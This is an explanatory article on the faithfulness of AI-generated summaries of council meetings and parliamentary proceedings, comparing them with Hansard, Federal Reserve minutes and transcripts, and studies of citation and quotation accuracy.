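# How Faithfully AI Summarizes Public Meetings and Official Proceedings

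## What records of public meetings are for, and how an AI summary can distort them

City councils, parliaments and planning boards do much of their business in public meetings, and the law usually requires them to keep a record. A clerk or parliamentary reporter used to write that record alone. Software now does part of the work. A speech recognizer turns the recording into text, and a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, condenses the text into a page or a few lines. Councils use the result as a first draft of their minutes, newsrooms use it to follow towns where they have no reporter, and small companies and volunteers send it directly to residents.

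All of these readers need the summary to be faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a summary contains only what its source supports and keeps the same speakers, positions and strength of claim. Fluent prose is not evidence of faithfulness. How much an error matters depends on why the reader needs the record.

### The kinds of record and who relies on them

A recording is the most complete record of a meeting, but it takes the longest to use. On October 5, 2026, a New York City Council hearing on the risks of AI ran for ten hours and had 106 speakers. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, a free online archive, provides that hearing as audio, an unedited transcript, a cleaned-up transcript and a table of all 830 speaking turns. BetaNYC advises users to check the video before quoting anyone.

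Some proceedings need a full transcript. In *Less Is More*, written for MRSC, a nonprofit that advises local governments in Washington State, the parliamentarian Ann Macfarlane argues that transcribing an ordinary council meeting takes far more clerk time than it is worth. She makes an exception for quasi-judicial hearings, in which a council rules on a particular case much as a court would, because someone may appeal the ruling. Researchers also want transcripts of large numbers of meetings. For *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings from 115 California cities to find out who speaks at them. The public speakers were older, whiter and more likely to own homes than registered voters in general, and far more of them came when land use and zoning were on the agenda.

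Parliaments often publish a substantially verbatim record, an edited transcript that keeps the speaker's meaning but not every word. Hansard, the official report of the UK Parliament, leaves out repetitions and obvious mistakes under its editing rules. It also records how each Member voted and publishes speeches online within about three hours. Journalists and voters use it to hold Members accountable for what they said.

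Minutes are shorter and carry more legal weight. In England and Wales, courts accept a council's minutes as evidence without further proof once the person presiding has signed them. Discussion minutes summarize the debate and record the decisions. Action minutes record motions, votes and decisions but not the discussion. Macfarlane prefers action minutes because detailed ones make the decisions harder to find and lead to arguments over how the clerk worded people's remarks. Los Altos, California, moved from verbatim to summary to action minutes because anyone can now watch the archived broadcast, according to the city's *Council Minutes*.

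Other places also require a record of the discussion. Palo Alto's municipal code, printed in American Legal Publishing's *City council minutes*, requires the clerk to post action minutes and prepare a separate summary of discussions. Montana's rules fall somewhere between the two kinds. According to MSU Extension Local Government Center's *What are minutes?* (2026), a clerk there must record the substance of everything members proposed, discussed or decided, and each member's vote. The guidance also calls for the exact wording of every motion, which is the part that a developer's lawyer or a public works department will later rely on.

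Unofficial summaries and newsletters have no legal standing, but for many residents they are the only account of the meeting. *The Rise of AI Local News* (CJR, 2025) profiles Civic Sunlight, a startup in Maine that uses language models to turn council videos into free newsletters for about twenty towns, with links to the matching moments in the video. *Hearst's new tool harnesses AI to expand local news coverage* (O'Rourke) reports that Assembly, a tool used by Hearst newspapers, transcribed 13,119 hours of government meetings between May 2024 and April 2025, and that journalists had it generate over 1,500 summaries for a rough idea of a meeting before opening the transcript. Journalists who go on to read the transcript can catch a bad summary. Newsletter subscribers could do the same by following the video links, but the newsletter appeals to them because it saves them from watching the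 video.

### From audio to published summary

The process starts with an audio recording, so if a member answers a question with the microphone off, or only nods, no later step can recover the answer.

A speech recognizer then turns the sound into words. Engineers grade recognizers by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. The measure weights every word equally. Suppose an official says "flooding could worsen, but we have not modeled it" and the recognizer drops the "not". The error rate is 11 percent for that nine-word sentence, but only 0.01 percent for a 10,000-word hearing with no other errors. Yet in the transcript, the official says the flooding has been modeled when it has not.

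Names and numbers cause particular trouble. The operator of citymeetings.nyc, an unofficial site that summarizes New York City Council meetings, gives the example of a spoken "70 million" that becomes "7 million" in the transcript and may travel from there into the summary. Recognizers also sometimes produce whole sentences that nobody spoke. Red Tape Recordings, an online archive of meetings, warns readers of an AI transcript about "plausible-sounding sentences that were never actually said". (The same transcript, of a council meeting in Fairmont, Minnesota, has the chair offering to "entertain emotion to close the meeting".)

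The next step is diarization, which splits a recording by voice so that each segment belongs to one speaker. The software identifies each speaker only by a label, such as Speaker 19. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2026) ran diarization on more than 1,500 council meetings and found that most of the remaining errors occurred when two people talked at once and the software merged their speech into one segment. Most members of the public speak once and briefly, so one bad merge can absorb everything a resident said into another speaker's segment.

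A language model usually matches the labels to names. In *The prompt I use for speaker identification in citymeetings.nyc*, voberoi (2024) tells the model to look for self-introductions and for moments when somebody else introduces or thanks the speaker. voberoi also warns in the prompt that roll calls are especially prone to diarization errors because the answers are short and come fast. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a single label covers both a council member's speech and the clerk reading out the roll, so giving that label the council member's name would attribute the clerk's words to the council member. Martin and Venugopal checked their own name-matching by hand and found that most of the wrong names were those of real participants credited with somebody else's words.

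A language model then writes the summary. It can correct some errors from earlier steps, since a misheard word often looks odd in context, but it can also repeat them and add its own. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial systems on simulated office meetings, asking, among other things, who had taken on which task. From audio alone, both systems named the right person less than half the time. They did much better with voice samples, slides and emails, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in identifying the participants.

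How an AI draft is checked depends on who publishes it. Minute, a tool from the UK government's AI team, transcribes an uploaded recording, identifies the speakers and drafts minutes from the transcript, according to NDX's *Minute*. At West Berkshire Council, an officer turns such a draft into the minutes, and the council insists that the AI does not create the final record. An editor can correct a draft, miss a plausible mistake or introduce a new one. Members then correct and approve the minutes at a later meeting, and any error they miss becomes part of the official account. A newsletter can publish a summary without an editor's check or members' approval. In November 2024 Civic Sunlight, which then had no human editors, told its readers in Concord, New Hampshire, that the city council had approved funding for two projects. According to CJR, the council had only discussed one of them and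 had funded the other years before. Even an accurate summary can be published under a misleading headline if whoever writes the headline leaves out a qualification.

### The names of the errors, and why faithful does not mean true

Omission is leaving out something said or decided that a reader needs to understand the proceedings. Misattribution is assigning a statement, position or action to the wrong person, or to the whole body when one member held it. Hallucination is content in a transcript or summary that contradicts the source or has no basis in it. *What's Wrong?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024), a study that marked errors in 200 meeting summaries, divides omissions and hallucinations into two types each. An omission is total when a key topic never appears, and partial when the topic appears without important detail. A hallucination is intrinsic if it misrepresents something in the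 transcript, and extrinsic if it adds something new.

Certainty distortion is a change in how firmly a text expresses a claim after someone rewords or summarizes it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) identify words and phrases that show how certain a claim is, such as "may", "could", "suggest" and "according to". Removing them strengthens the claim without changing its topic or facts, so the researchers treat certainty separately from factual accuracy. To measure certainty distortion at scale, they used an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or checks another model's output, after comparing its judgments with those of 129 people.

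Inclusion bias is a systematic difference in how fully summaries cover the contributions of different groups of speakers. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) looked for it in summaries of European Parliament debates, comparing speakers by party, language and when they spoke in the debate. Detecting it requires many summaries, because a single omitted speaker doesn't establish a pattern.

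None of these terms concerns whether the speaker was right. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates faithfulness errors, where the output diverges from the material the model received, from factuality errors, where it contradicts the real world. The operator of citymeetings.nyc uses the same distinction to decide what to correct. If a speaker made a false statement and the summary reports it accurately, the operator leaves the summary as it is, with the claim attributed to the speaker. If the summary misrepresents the speaker, even by leaving something out, the operator wants to fix it. This seems clearly the right policy for a record, because software that quietly corrected a council member's wrong budget figure would hide a mistake that voters have a right to see.

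### An invented zoning hearing

A town council holds a hearing on whether to rezone a disused lumber yard on Mill Lane for 40 apartments. Councilor Okafor opposes the rezoning because the site floods. Councilor Brandt will vote for it only if the developer first builds a retention basin, a pond that holds back storm water. Ruiz, the town engineer, tells the council that flooding could worsen on Creek Street, downhill from the site, but that her office has not modeled it. Doyle, who lives on Creek Street, objects because water came into his basement twice last spring, and he wants a flood study before anyone votes. The mayor closes the hearing and sets the vote for June 9.

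An AI summary of this might read as follows:

1. The council held a hearing on rezoning the former Mill Lane lumber yard for 40 apartments.
2. Council members expressed support for the project, subject to drainage improvements.
3. The town engineer reported that the development will worsen flooding on Creek Street.
4. A local resident spoke about drainage in the area.
5. The council directed staff to complete a flood study before its vote on June 9.

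| Line | What happened at the hearing | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | As written | None |
| 2 | Brandt alone offered support, on one specific condition; Okafor was opposed | Misattribution of Brandt's position to the whole council; omission of Okafor's opposition |
| 3 | Ruiz said flooding "could" worsen and that nobody had modeled it | Certainty distortion; omission of the missing model |
| 4 | Doyle objected and asked for a study before the vote | Partial omission: the topic survives without the objection or the request |
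| 5 | Nobody directed staff to do anything; the date is right | Hallucination |

The labels overlap slightly. Line 5 clearly came from Doyle's request, so a strict marker might call it a misattribution, but "hallucination" fits better because the council took no such action. It is also the line most likely to do harm, because Doyle may read it, conclude that he got his study, and stay home on June 9. Line 3 could turn out to be true if somebody runs the model and the water rises, but it would still be unfaithful to what Ruiz told the council.

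A careful editor with the recording would catch most of that. A second summary is harder to fault:

1. The council held a hearing on rezoning the former Mill Lane lumber yard for 40 apartments.
2. Councilor Brandt said she would vote for the rezoning if the developer first built a retention basin.
3. The town engineer said her office has not modeled any effect on flooding.
4. A Creek Street resident described water in his basement last spring.
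5. The council will vote on June 9.

Every line of the summary matches the recording, but the summary leaves out Okafor, keeps Ruiz's caveat without her warning, and reduces Doyle's objection to an anecdote. A reader would conclude that the project has one supporter on the council and no opponent, and that the engineer had nothing to report. Because these distortions all come from omission, anyone who measures these systems has to count omissions separately from inaccurate statements.

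Not every gap should be treated this way, since a summary is meant to leave things out. Action minutes of the same hearing might run to two lines, giving only the subject and the date of the vote. Omitting all four speakers would mislead nobody, because readers of action minutes do not expect a record of the debate. A summary becomes misleading when it reports some positions and not others. Readers who see Brandt named may assume that nobody else on the council took a side.

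*JANUS* (2026) reviews the classic studies of how people mislead with true statements, including work on paltering, which means doing so deliberately. Software can mislead this way without any intent. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people check 1,600 summaries of news articles from systems that could only copy passages out of the original. Thirty percent had at least one problem, mostly a "that's why" or a "he" separated from what it referred to. In about 5 percent, the references were intact but the choice of passages was still misleading, which is closer to the Mill Lane case. Those systems are old and news articles are tidier than hearings, so the percentages don't carry over to council meetings. But if copied sentences can mislead, checking a summary one sentence at a time isn't enough.

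Standard automatic scores can also miss the problem. Cunningham and colleagues point out that they can stay high when a summary turns a speaker's opposition into support, or leaves a speaker out, if someone else in the debate held a similar view. Okafor and Doyle object on the same ground, so a summary that kept Doyle and dropped Okafor might score only slightly lower, even though only one of them has a vote on June 9.

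## How human minutes and parliamentary reports differ from what was said

Human records of meetings also omit and reword what was said, so a fair test compares an AI summary with both the recording and the record a competent clerk or reporter would have written. Researchers can measure how much human records omit and reword only where both the edited record and something close to the full speech survive. Most of the evidence comes from the UK Parliament, which broadcasts its debates and publishes an edited record, Hansard, and from the US Federal Reserve, which publishes edited minutes of its interest-rate meetings and later releases the transcripts.

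### How Hansard got its standard

Early parliamentary reporting had very low standards. In the 18th century Parliament banned reports of its debates, but magazines printed them anyway. *Speech in the British Hansard* (Alexander, 2023) recounts how Samuel Johnson, later famous for his dictionary, wrote some of these reports despite having been in the gallery of the House of Commons only once. Other people brought him the subject, the speakers' names, the side each took and some notes of their arguments, and he composed the speeches at home. When dinner guests praised his impartiality, he replied that he had taken care "that the whig dogs should not have the best of it".

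Hansard began in the early 1800s as a compilation, mostly of newspaper reports. Its editor told a committee in 1862 that he vouched for the good faith of the reports but not for their literal accuracy. In March 1840 the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, spoke about a quarrel between the Ottoman sultan and the pasha of Egypt, and his speech survives in several versions. In the *Mirror of Parliament*, a rival publication with shorthand writers, Palmerston says "my opinion is, that the Pacha is the aggressor". The *Morning Chronicle* printed the point as a flat statement that the pasha was the aggressor, and Hansard copied the *Chronicle* almost word for word. There is no recording, so nobody can tell whether the *Chronicle* dropped "my opinion is" or the *Mirror* added it. If the *Mirror* was right, Hansard's version is a certainty distortion, because it presents Palmerston's opinion as fact.

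Members eventually lost patience with secondhand reports. In 1893 a Commons committee set the "substantially verbatim" standard, which called for a full report in the first person that could be tidied but would omit "nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech or illustrates the argument". Another committee repeated the wording in 1907, and Parliament took over the reporting in 1909. Hansard's staff still work to that definition, so they have to decide which words add meaning.

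### What the editors take out

Two linguists, Stef Slembrouck in 1992 and Sandra Mollin in 2007, compared modern Hansard with recordings of the chamber. According to Alexander's summary of their work, Hansard removes features such as repetitions, hesitations, contractions, "you" meaning people in general, "going to" for the future and, often, intensifying adverbs. Edwards reports in *Curating the Record of Free Speech in Parliament* that in Mollin's sample from a 2006 debate, the speakers used 43,793 words and Hansard printed 35,661, a cut of nearly a fifth.

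That doesn't mean a fifth of the content was lost. Alexander has sat with Hansard reporters at work on several occasions and describes the kinds of edits they make. Suppose a member says, "I mean, I am, I am actually very, very opposed to this amendment." After several such edits, Hansard might print "I oppose the amendment." This removes the filler, the false start and "actually", changes "am opposed to" to "oppose", and cuts 13 words to four. The member's position is intact but less emphatic. Members have complained about this. In 1944 a committee heard that Hansard printed "shall not" for "shan't", at some cost to emphasis and vividness, and decided to leave such choices to the editor.

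Hedges are especially difficult to edit. Reporters commonly cut "I think" and "I believe" when they judge the phrase to be a habit of speech, and keep it when the speaker is marking a perception. They can spend a fair amount of time on these decisions and often consult colleagues. A program that counted missing hedges would therefore penalize Hansard for many deletions that didn't change the meaning. But a reporter can also mistake real doubt for a habit of speech and cut it, which makes the member sound surer in print than in the chamber. Alexander, who finds it hard to fault any of the changes, gives no count of such mistakes.

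The reporters have information that a recording lacks. They take turns sitting in the chamber for five to ten minutes each, so they can see whom a speaker is pointing at and hear the opening words of a speech before the microphone is switched on. They can also send the member a note to ask about anything unclear.

Hansard includes an interruption only if the person speaking responds to it. In *The Transcription and Representation of Spoken Political Discourse*, Cribb and Rochford examined how Hansard treats Prime Minister's Questions, the usually noisy weekly session in which members question the head of government. Coventry University's *More modern method needed to record parliamentary debate, research suggests* (2018) reports that they found some imprecise transcription, many changes to words and grammar, and very little about how people spoke or how the chamber reacted. Rochford argues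 there that shouts of agreement or dismay can subtly alter the meaning of what someone has said. This seems right, and omitting the shouts is the clearest way Hansard loses disagreement, because a minister who struggled to answer over shouts of dismay appears in the record to have spoken without interruption.

Cribb and Rochford accept that Hansard does what it sets out to do. They want Parliament to supplement it with easy access to the audio and some notation for interruptions, rather than change how reporters edit speeches.

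### Corrections and deletions

Hansard reporters correct members' procedural language without marking the change. If a member says "this chamber" where the rules require "this House", or addresses the Lords as "you" instead of "your Lordships", the reporter writes the correct form.

Members can also request changes. In November 1929, Hugh O'Neill MP complained that a minister had openly admitted altering "what I actually did say into what I ought to have said". Another member had asked follow-up questions based on wrong figures that the minister gave in the chamber, and he complained that the questions looked "positively ridiculous" once the minister corrected the figures in the report. The Speaker ruled that members could correct errors and grammar and restore words that the reporters hadn't heard, and that reporters would look into any large discrepancy.

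The second complaint is easy to overlook. A correction can make one person's words more accurate and misrepresent the person who replied to them.

Deleting words outright is rarer. In India's lower house, the Lok Sabha, Rule 380 lets the Speaker expunge words that are defamatory, indecent, unparliamentary or undignified. The published debates mark the gap with asterisks and a footnote, so readers know that words were removed on the chair's order. Edwards describes New Zealand members of parliament who tried to use the corrections process to retract unfortunate remarks, and notes that Hansard there once left certain debates unreported, arguably including the frankest ones.

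### Why the Federal Reserve is a good test

Hansard keeps the speakers' names and most of their words. Minutes compress far more, and usually nobody can check what they left out because there is no transcript.

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, is an exception. When every seat is filled, seven governors and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks take part, though only 12 of these 19 people vote at any one time. The Fed publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting and a transcript after five years (Meade, Burk and Josselyn, 2015, *The FOMC meeting minutes*). The minutes describe the range of views but give names only when recording the vote, while the transcript gives the names and nearly every word. A researcher can therefore compare the minutes with the transcript for well over a hundred meetings, and check both against what the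 committee did next.

Apel, Blix Grimaldi and Hull (2022), in *How Much Information Do Monetary Policy Committees Disclose?*, asked whether the minutes leave out anything that would help an outsider predict interest rates. An earlier working-paper version, Apel, Blix Grimaldi and Hull (2019), gives the details and covers 136 meetings between 1993 and 2012.

Their main measure is hawkishness, the degree to which a text leans toward raising rates. (A text that leans toward cutting them is dovish.) They built a dictionary of economic terms and the words that modify them. "Inflation" with "rising" nearby in the same sentence counts as a hawkish phrase, and "inflation" with "subdued" nearby counts as a dovish one. If a document has H hawkish phrases and D dovish ones, its score is

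1 + (H − D) / (H + D)

The score runs from 0, when every phrase is dovish, to 2, when every phrase is hawkish. For each meeting, the researchers scored the minutes, the whole transcript and the chair's remarks. They then tested how well the scores predicted whether the committee would raise, hold or cut rates at its next meeting, after allowing for inflation, employment, house and share prices, the public's inflation expectations and the existing interest rate.

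Without the transcripts in the model, more hawkish minutes predicted a higher probability of a rate increase. When the transcripts were added, they made a statistically detectable contribution, but the minutes and the chair's remarks did not. An increase of one standard deviation in a transcript's hawkishness was associated with a rise of 14 percentage points in the probability of a rate increase. The published article adds that the transcripts contain predictive information missing even from federal funds futures, the market in which traders bet on the Fed's interest rate.

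The average score was 1.17 for the minutes and 1.18 for the transcripts, so whoever wrote the minutes did not consistently tilt them toward higher or lower rates. The minutes lost information about individual meetings, and part of the reason may be their length. A short document has fewer phrases to count, which makes its score noisier, and a noisy score predicts less well even if the writer chose the content fairly. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of brevity from the effect of selection, so it doesn't prove that the Fed hides things.

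Apel and colleagues also tried to measure agreement among the members. Nobody had labeled the FOMC transcripts for agreement, so they trained a model on US congressional speeches labeled by whether the speaker supported the bill. By this measure, agreement tended to rise before the committee raised rates. This result is weaker than the one on hawkishness, because the model correctly classified only 65 percent of the congressional speeches it wasn't trained on, and central bankers don't talk much like members of Congress.

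### What "several participants" means

Minutes that don't name anyone need another way to show how many people held a view. The FOMC's minutes use a ranked vocabulary, which Meade and colleagues list from most people to fewest: "all", "all but one", "almost all", "most", "many", "several", "few", "a couple" or "two", and "one". They also include "some" and "a number of", which appear fairly often, but don't rank them.

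The list assigns no numbers to the vaguer words. A reader can tell that "many" is more than "several", but with 19 people at the table, "several" could be four or seven. With no counting word, "participants judged" implies that nearly everybody did. A journalist or language model that shortens "several participants judged" to "participants judged" therefore presents the view of a handful of people as a near-consensus.

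Meade and colleagues counted these words in the minutes from 2005 to 2014. Among statements about participants' views, the share that expressed consensus or near-consensus fell from nearly 60 percent to about 25 percent. Over the same years, the average length of the minutes doubled from just under 4,200 words to about 8,350. Part of the explanation is probably that policymakers disagreed more after the financial crisis, when the Fed was trying unfamiliar policies. But longer minutes also have more room for minority views. Meade and colleagues acknowledge that the counts fit either explanation, and the minutes alone aren't enough to decide between them.

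### Disagreement that never reaches the vote

Action minutes, which record only decisions and votes, would make the FOMC look almost unanimous, since members voted no just 6.93 percent of the time between 1976 and 2018. In *Agree to Disagree*, Tsang and Yang (2025) aim to measure what they call hidden dissent, which is disagreement that members express in the meeting but not in their votes.

In their example, from May 1998, Cathy Minehan, president of the Boston Fed, warned about inflation and argued for tighter policy. President Broaddus of the Richmond Fed said he too would prefer a small move that day. The committee left rates unchanged, and Minehan voted for the decision. A list of votes would count her as a supporter and omit Broaddus, who had no vote at that meeting. The list would be accurate, but it would not show that either of them had objected.

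To find such cases in bulk, Tsang and Yang trained a model on 3,523 examples, each pairing what one member said at one meeting with how that member voted. The model turns each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning. It then compares the member's sentences with the chair's, because the chair consistently votes with the majority and so speaks for the eventual decision. The model outputs the probability that the member will vote no, which Tsang and Yang use as the hidden-dissent score. Scores range from near 0 for a member who talks just like the chair to near 1 for one who sounds like a dissenter.

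The score picks up objections that don't fit on a scale from dovish to hawkish. Jerry Jordan, another bank president, dissented in 1992 in favor of easier policy and in 1994 in favor of tighter policy. Both times, his real complaint was that the Fed lacked a credible, systematic approach, and the model gave him similar scores, 0.82 and 0.80.

The model correctly predicted 84 percent of votes in examples held back for testing, but always guessing "yes" would be right about 93 percent of the time on the actual mix of votes. The relationship between its scores and other data is better evidence that the model is useful. Average hidden dissent goes up when inflation rises or unemployment falls, while official dissent shows no reliable link with either. Hidden dissent also tracks how far apart members are in their anonymous forecasts of the right interest rate, a separate source of information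 about the same disagreement.

The name "hidden dissent" can be misleading. A member can arrive with objections, hear good answers and sincerely vote yes, and the model would still score that person as a hidden dissenter. Some of what Tsang and Yang measure is surely suppressed disagreement, as with Minehan, but some of it could be persuasion, and it is often impossible to tell which from the transcript of a single speech.

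Minutes written in prose preserve some of this disagreement. Tsang and Yang found that stock and bond prices reacted to the hidden dissent their model detected in the FOMC's minutes. Investors evidently learned something from the "several participants" sentences that they hadn't learned from the vote.

### How publication changes what people say

So far, the obvious remedy for lossy minutes is to publish the transcript. The FOMC tried that, and the members began to talk differently.

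According to Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, the Fed had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the Fed had kept typed transcripts of the tapes in its archives. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", because people would stop trying out half-formed ideas. From November 1993, members who had thought they were speaking privately knew that they were not. Because this change surprised most of them and happened for reasons unrelated to how they debated, it works as a natural experiment.

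Ellen Meade and David Stasavage were the first to use this experiment. In 2008 they reported that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chair once they knew the public would read the transcripts.

Hansen and colleagues studied transcripts of 149 meetings from Greenspan's time as chair. After 1993 the meetings became less interactive and more scripted, and members quoted more figures. Because the economy had changed as well, the researchers also compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. They expected newcomers to react more strongly to publicity because they have more of a reputation to build. In the discussion of policy, newcomers interjected less and used less dissenting language. But in the earlier discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, they brought more numbers and covered a wider range of topics. Their colleagues also took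 up their topics more than before. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was probably at least as large as the loss from conformity.

Sweden is a second case, with a much shorter publication delay. Until June 2007, the minutes of the Riksbank, the Swedish central bank, used phrases such as "one member considered". After that they named the speakers, and the bank published them about ten days after the meeting. Apel, Blix Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of increased transparency on an individualistic monetary policy committee*, compared 59 sets of anonymous minutes with 66 sets that named speakers. The named minutes were longer and had more data and references to research. They also had fewer separate contributions, about 14 per meeting compared with 18 before, and members referred more often to their own earlier positions.

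The researchers had no recordings. The people who wrote the minutes may have changed their style when they started using names, which could account for some of the apparent change in the meetings. The style of the minutes doesn't affect the record of votes. Members departed from the majority less often after 2007, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded one member who had argued a minority position at great length.

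Anonymity protects speakers less than it appears to. The same team tested whether software could identify speakers from the text alone, using minutes from after 2007 so they could check the answers. Standard methods were right 60 to 65 percent of the time, and using more features raised accuracy to well above 80 percent.

The Bank of England has looked for a compromise by publishing transcripts of only the second day of its committee's two-day meetings, after eight years. The committee debates freely on the first day and reads out prepared statements on the second. Since November 2025, the minutes have also included statements by individual members.

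All of this applies only imperfectly to a city council. FOMC members had something to lose in 1993 because they met in private, whereas council members already speak in front of the public and often a camera. Greenspan's argument is much stronger for closed sessions and internal working groups, where cheap transcription now makes it easy to create a full record that nobody used to keep.

### The case for editing, and who answers for it

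The oldest argument for editing is that speech reads badly. John Campbell, who reported debates as a young man and later became Lord Chancellor, wrote that the slips and repetitions listeners hardly notice in a speech "would offend and perplex us" in print. He thought fidelity was the first requirement of a report and that editing was compatible with it. In the 1929 dispute, O'Neill took the opposite view, that the official report should give what members actually said, with an accuracy nobody could question.

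How much detail minutes need depends on what readers use them for. Apel and colleagues think a brief record may be enough to hold a central bank to account, and that the lost detail matters mainly to people trying to predict the next decision. They do not conclude from their results that central banks should publish more. The Riksbank's staff argued in 2007 that naming members in the minutes would help with both purposes, since outsiders could then assess each member's reasoning. The argument for names seems stronger still for elected bodies, because voters choose between individual councilors and a summary that attributes an objection to "one member" is of limited use to them.

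Editing also gives editors power, and some have abused it. Edwards describes how J. Grattan Grey, New Zealand's chief Hansard reporter, sold articles critical of the government to the *New York Times* in 1899. A parliamentary committee resolved that Hansard reporters must stay out of politics. Grey wrote more articles, attacking the decision to send troops to the war in South Africa. He then put into Hansard a letter critical of the war that a member had mentioned in debate but had not read out. If a language model added text that nobody had spoken in the House, it would count as a hallucination, even if the text was real.

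Everyone knew Grey was in charge of the report. The House voted unanimously for an inquiry into his articles, and he had to defend himself before a committee. He argued that nobody had told him about the rule directly. Edwards names members' right to correct their speeches and Parliament's oversight of the staff as safeguards against a partial reporter. Both depend on having somebody to complain to.

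Human records are a less demanding standard for AI summaries than recordings are. Hansard leaves out the shouting, and the FOMC's minutes leave out names and some of what the members' discussion would tell an outsider about the next decision. It would be unreasonable to fault software for every omission of that kind. But a reader of Hansard can look up the rule its reporters follow, and a reader of the FOMC's minutes can find out that "many" means more members than "several". When a language model writes that "several members raised concerns", there is usually no such rule for the word, and it might mean two people or ten. Publishers of AI summaries could adopt the older practice without new technology, by stating what their summaries leave out and naming the person responsible for them.

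## How often people and AI systems misquote their sources

Readers expect Hansard to reword speech, but they hold quotations and citations to a stricter standard, because these are meant to show that a particular source supports a particular statement. Researchers have counted how often the source does not support the statement in medical papers, newspapers and the answers of AI assistants. The rates differ enormously, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to count.

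### Citations in medical papers

Medicine has the largest body of evidence. Researchers there use "quotation error" to mean that a paper cites a source for a claim the source does not support, even if the paper doesn't quote the source directly.

Researchers look for quotation errors by picking references from published articles, usually at random, and checking whether each source supports the sentence that cites it. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 such studies, covering 32,074 quotations. They estimate that about one in six quotations (16.9 percent) is wrong in some way. Major errors, where the source seriously conflicts with the claim or has no bearing on it, occur in 8.0 percent of quotations, and minor errors in 7.8 percent. One paper, for example, referred to "42 patients" when its source had described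 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The pooled rate has not improved since the 1980s, though individual studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly report anything from 5 to 46 percent.

The same two researchers had published a much higher estimate ten years earlier. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the total error rate at 25.4 percent and the rate of major errors at 11.9 percent, based on 28 studies. The estimate fell because the researchers changed how they counted, not because medical authors became more careful. Many of the older studies divided the number of errors by the number of sources checked, although papers often cite the same source more than once (1.56 times on average). Suppose a group of papers cites 100 sources a total of 156 times and gets 25 citations wrong. Dividing by sources gives an error rate of 25 percent, while dividing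 by citations gives 16 percent. For the 2025 review, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of citations wherever a study hadn't reported it. When they recounted the original 28 studies in the same way, the total fell from 25.4 to 17.0 percent.

The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, arrived at 14.5 percent partly by excluding indirect citations where the data allowed. These cite, for example, a review article instead of the original research, and many researchers count them as errors even when the claim is correct. Severity is also a matter of judgment. Mogull classes overgeneralizations as minor, including one paper's claim that a vitamin level had no association with cancer, when the source had studied only breast cancer. By that standard, the Mill Lane summary's change from the engineer's "could"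 to "will" might count as minor, though the engineer would probably disagree.

A line in a meeting summary with a link to the video is similar to a medical citation, and a checker could score it the same way. The medical rate is therefore a rough comparison for individual paraphrased statements, but not a target for whole summaries. Unlike a summarizer, medical authors choose sources to support their own argument, which gives them a reason to overstate what a source says. The medical studies also don't count what the authors left out.

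### Quotations in the press

Researchers can check a printed quotation of spoken words by comparing it with a recording or asking the person quoted. In *Between Quotation Marks* (1989), the linguist Adrienne Lehrer compared newspaper quotations with recordings and found that many were not word for word, but that most of the changes did not distort the speaker's meaning.

Scott Maier surveyed 4,800 people who had been sources for stories in 14 US newspapers for *Accuracy Matters* (2005). They reported errors in 61 percent of the stories, but that figure covers errors of every kind, so it can't serve as a misquotation rate. The method also has a weakness, because people judge a quotation against their own memory of what they said, and some would prefer to have said something else. For example, the British minister who corrected his figures in the official report in 1929 would presumably have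 reported an error in a newspaper that quoted him accurately.

American libel law has had to decide how much rewording is too much. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson complained that the journalist Janet Malcolm had invented quotations. In one of them he described himself as an "intellectual gigolo" in the eyes of senior colleagues. The tapes did not contain the phrase, though they did have him saying that these colleagues considered him a private asset but a public liability. The Supreme Court ruled that deliberately changing a speaker's words does not by itself amount to a knowing falsehood. The change must materially alter the meaning, and the Court thought a jury could find that this one did. (A jury later found for Malcolm.)

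That test is sensible for libel but too lenient for a public record. A resident who sees quotation marks in a summary will assume the words inside them are the speaker's own, and may repeat them to the speaker at the next meeting.

### How quickly people forget the wording

Reporters and clerks reword speech partly because they cannot remember it exactly. In *Recognition Memory for Syntactic and Semantic Aspects of Connected Discourse* (1967), the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs played short recorded passages to listeners, then asked whether a given sentence had appeared in exactly that form. Some sentences were unchanged, some had the same meaning in different words or a different order, and some had a new meaning.

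Listeners noticed changes in both form and meaning when they were tested immediately after the original sentence. After another 80 syllables of the passage, which took about 27 seconds, they did little better than guessing when only the form had changed, but they still caught most changes of meaning. The test was fairly easy because listeners only had to recognize a sentence, whereas a person who writes down a quotation from memory has to produce it.

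In *Pragmatics in Memory* (1977), Janice Keenan, Brian MacWhinney and Deborah Mayhew tested people on an ordinary lunchtime discussion. Participants remembered the exact wording of remarks with a personal edge, such as jokes and digs, much better than that of neutral statements. If this carries over to council meetings, a clerk will remember the wording of an insult better than the wording of a drainage condition.

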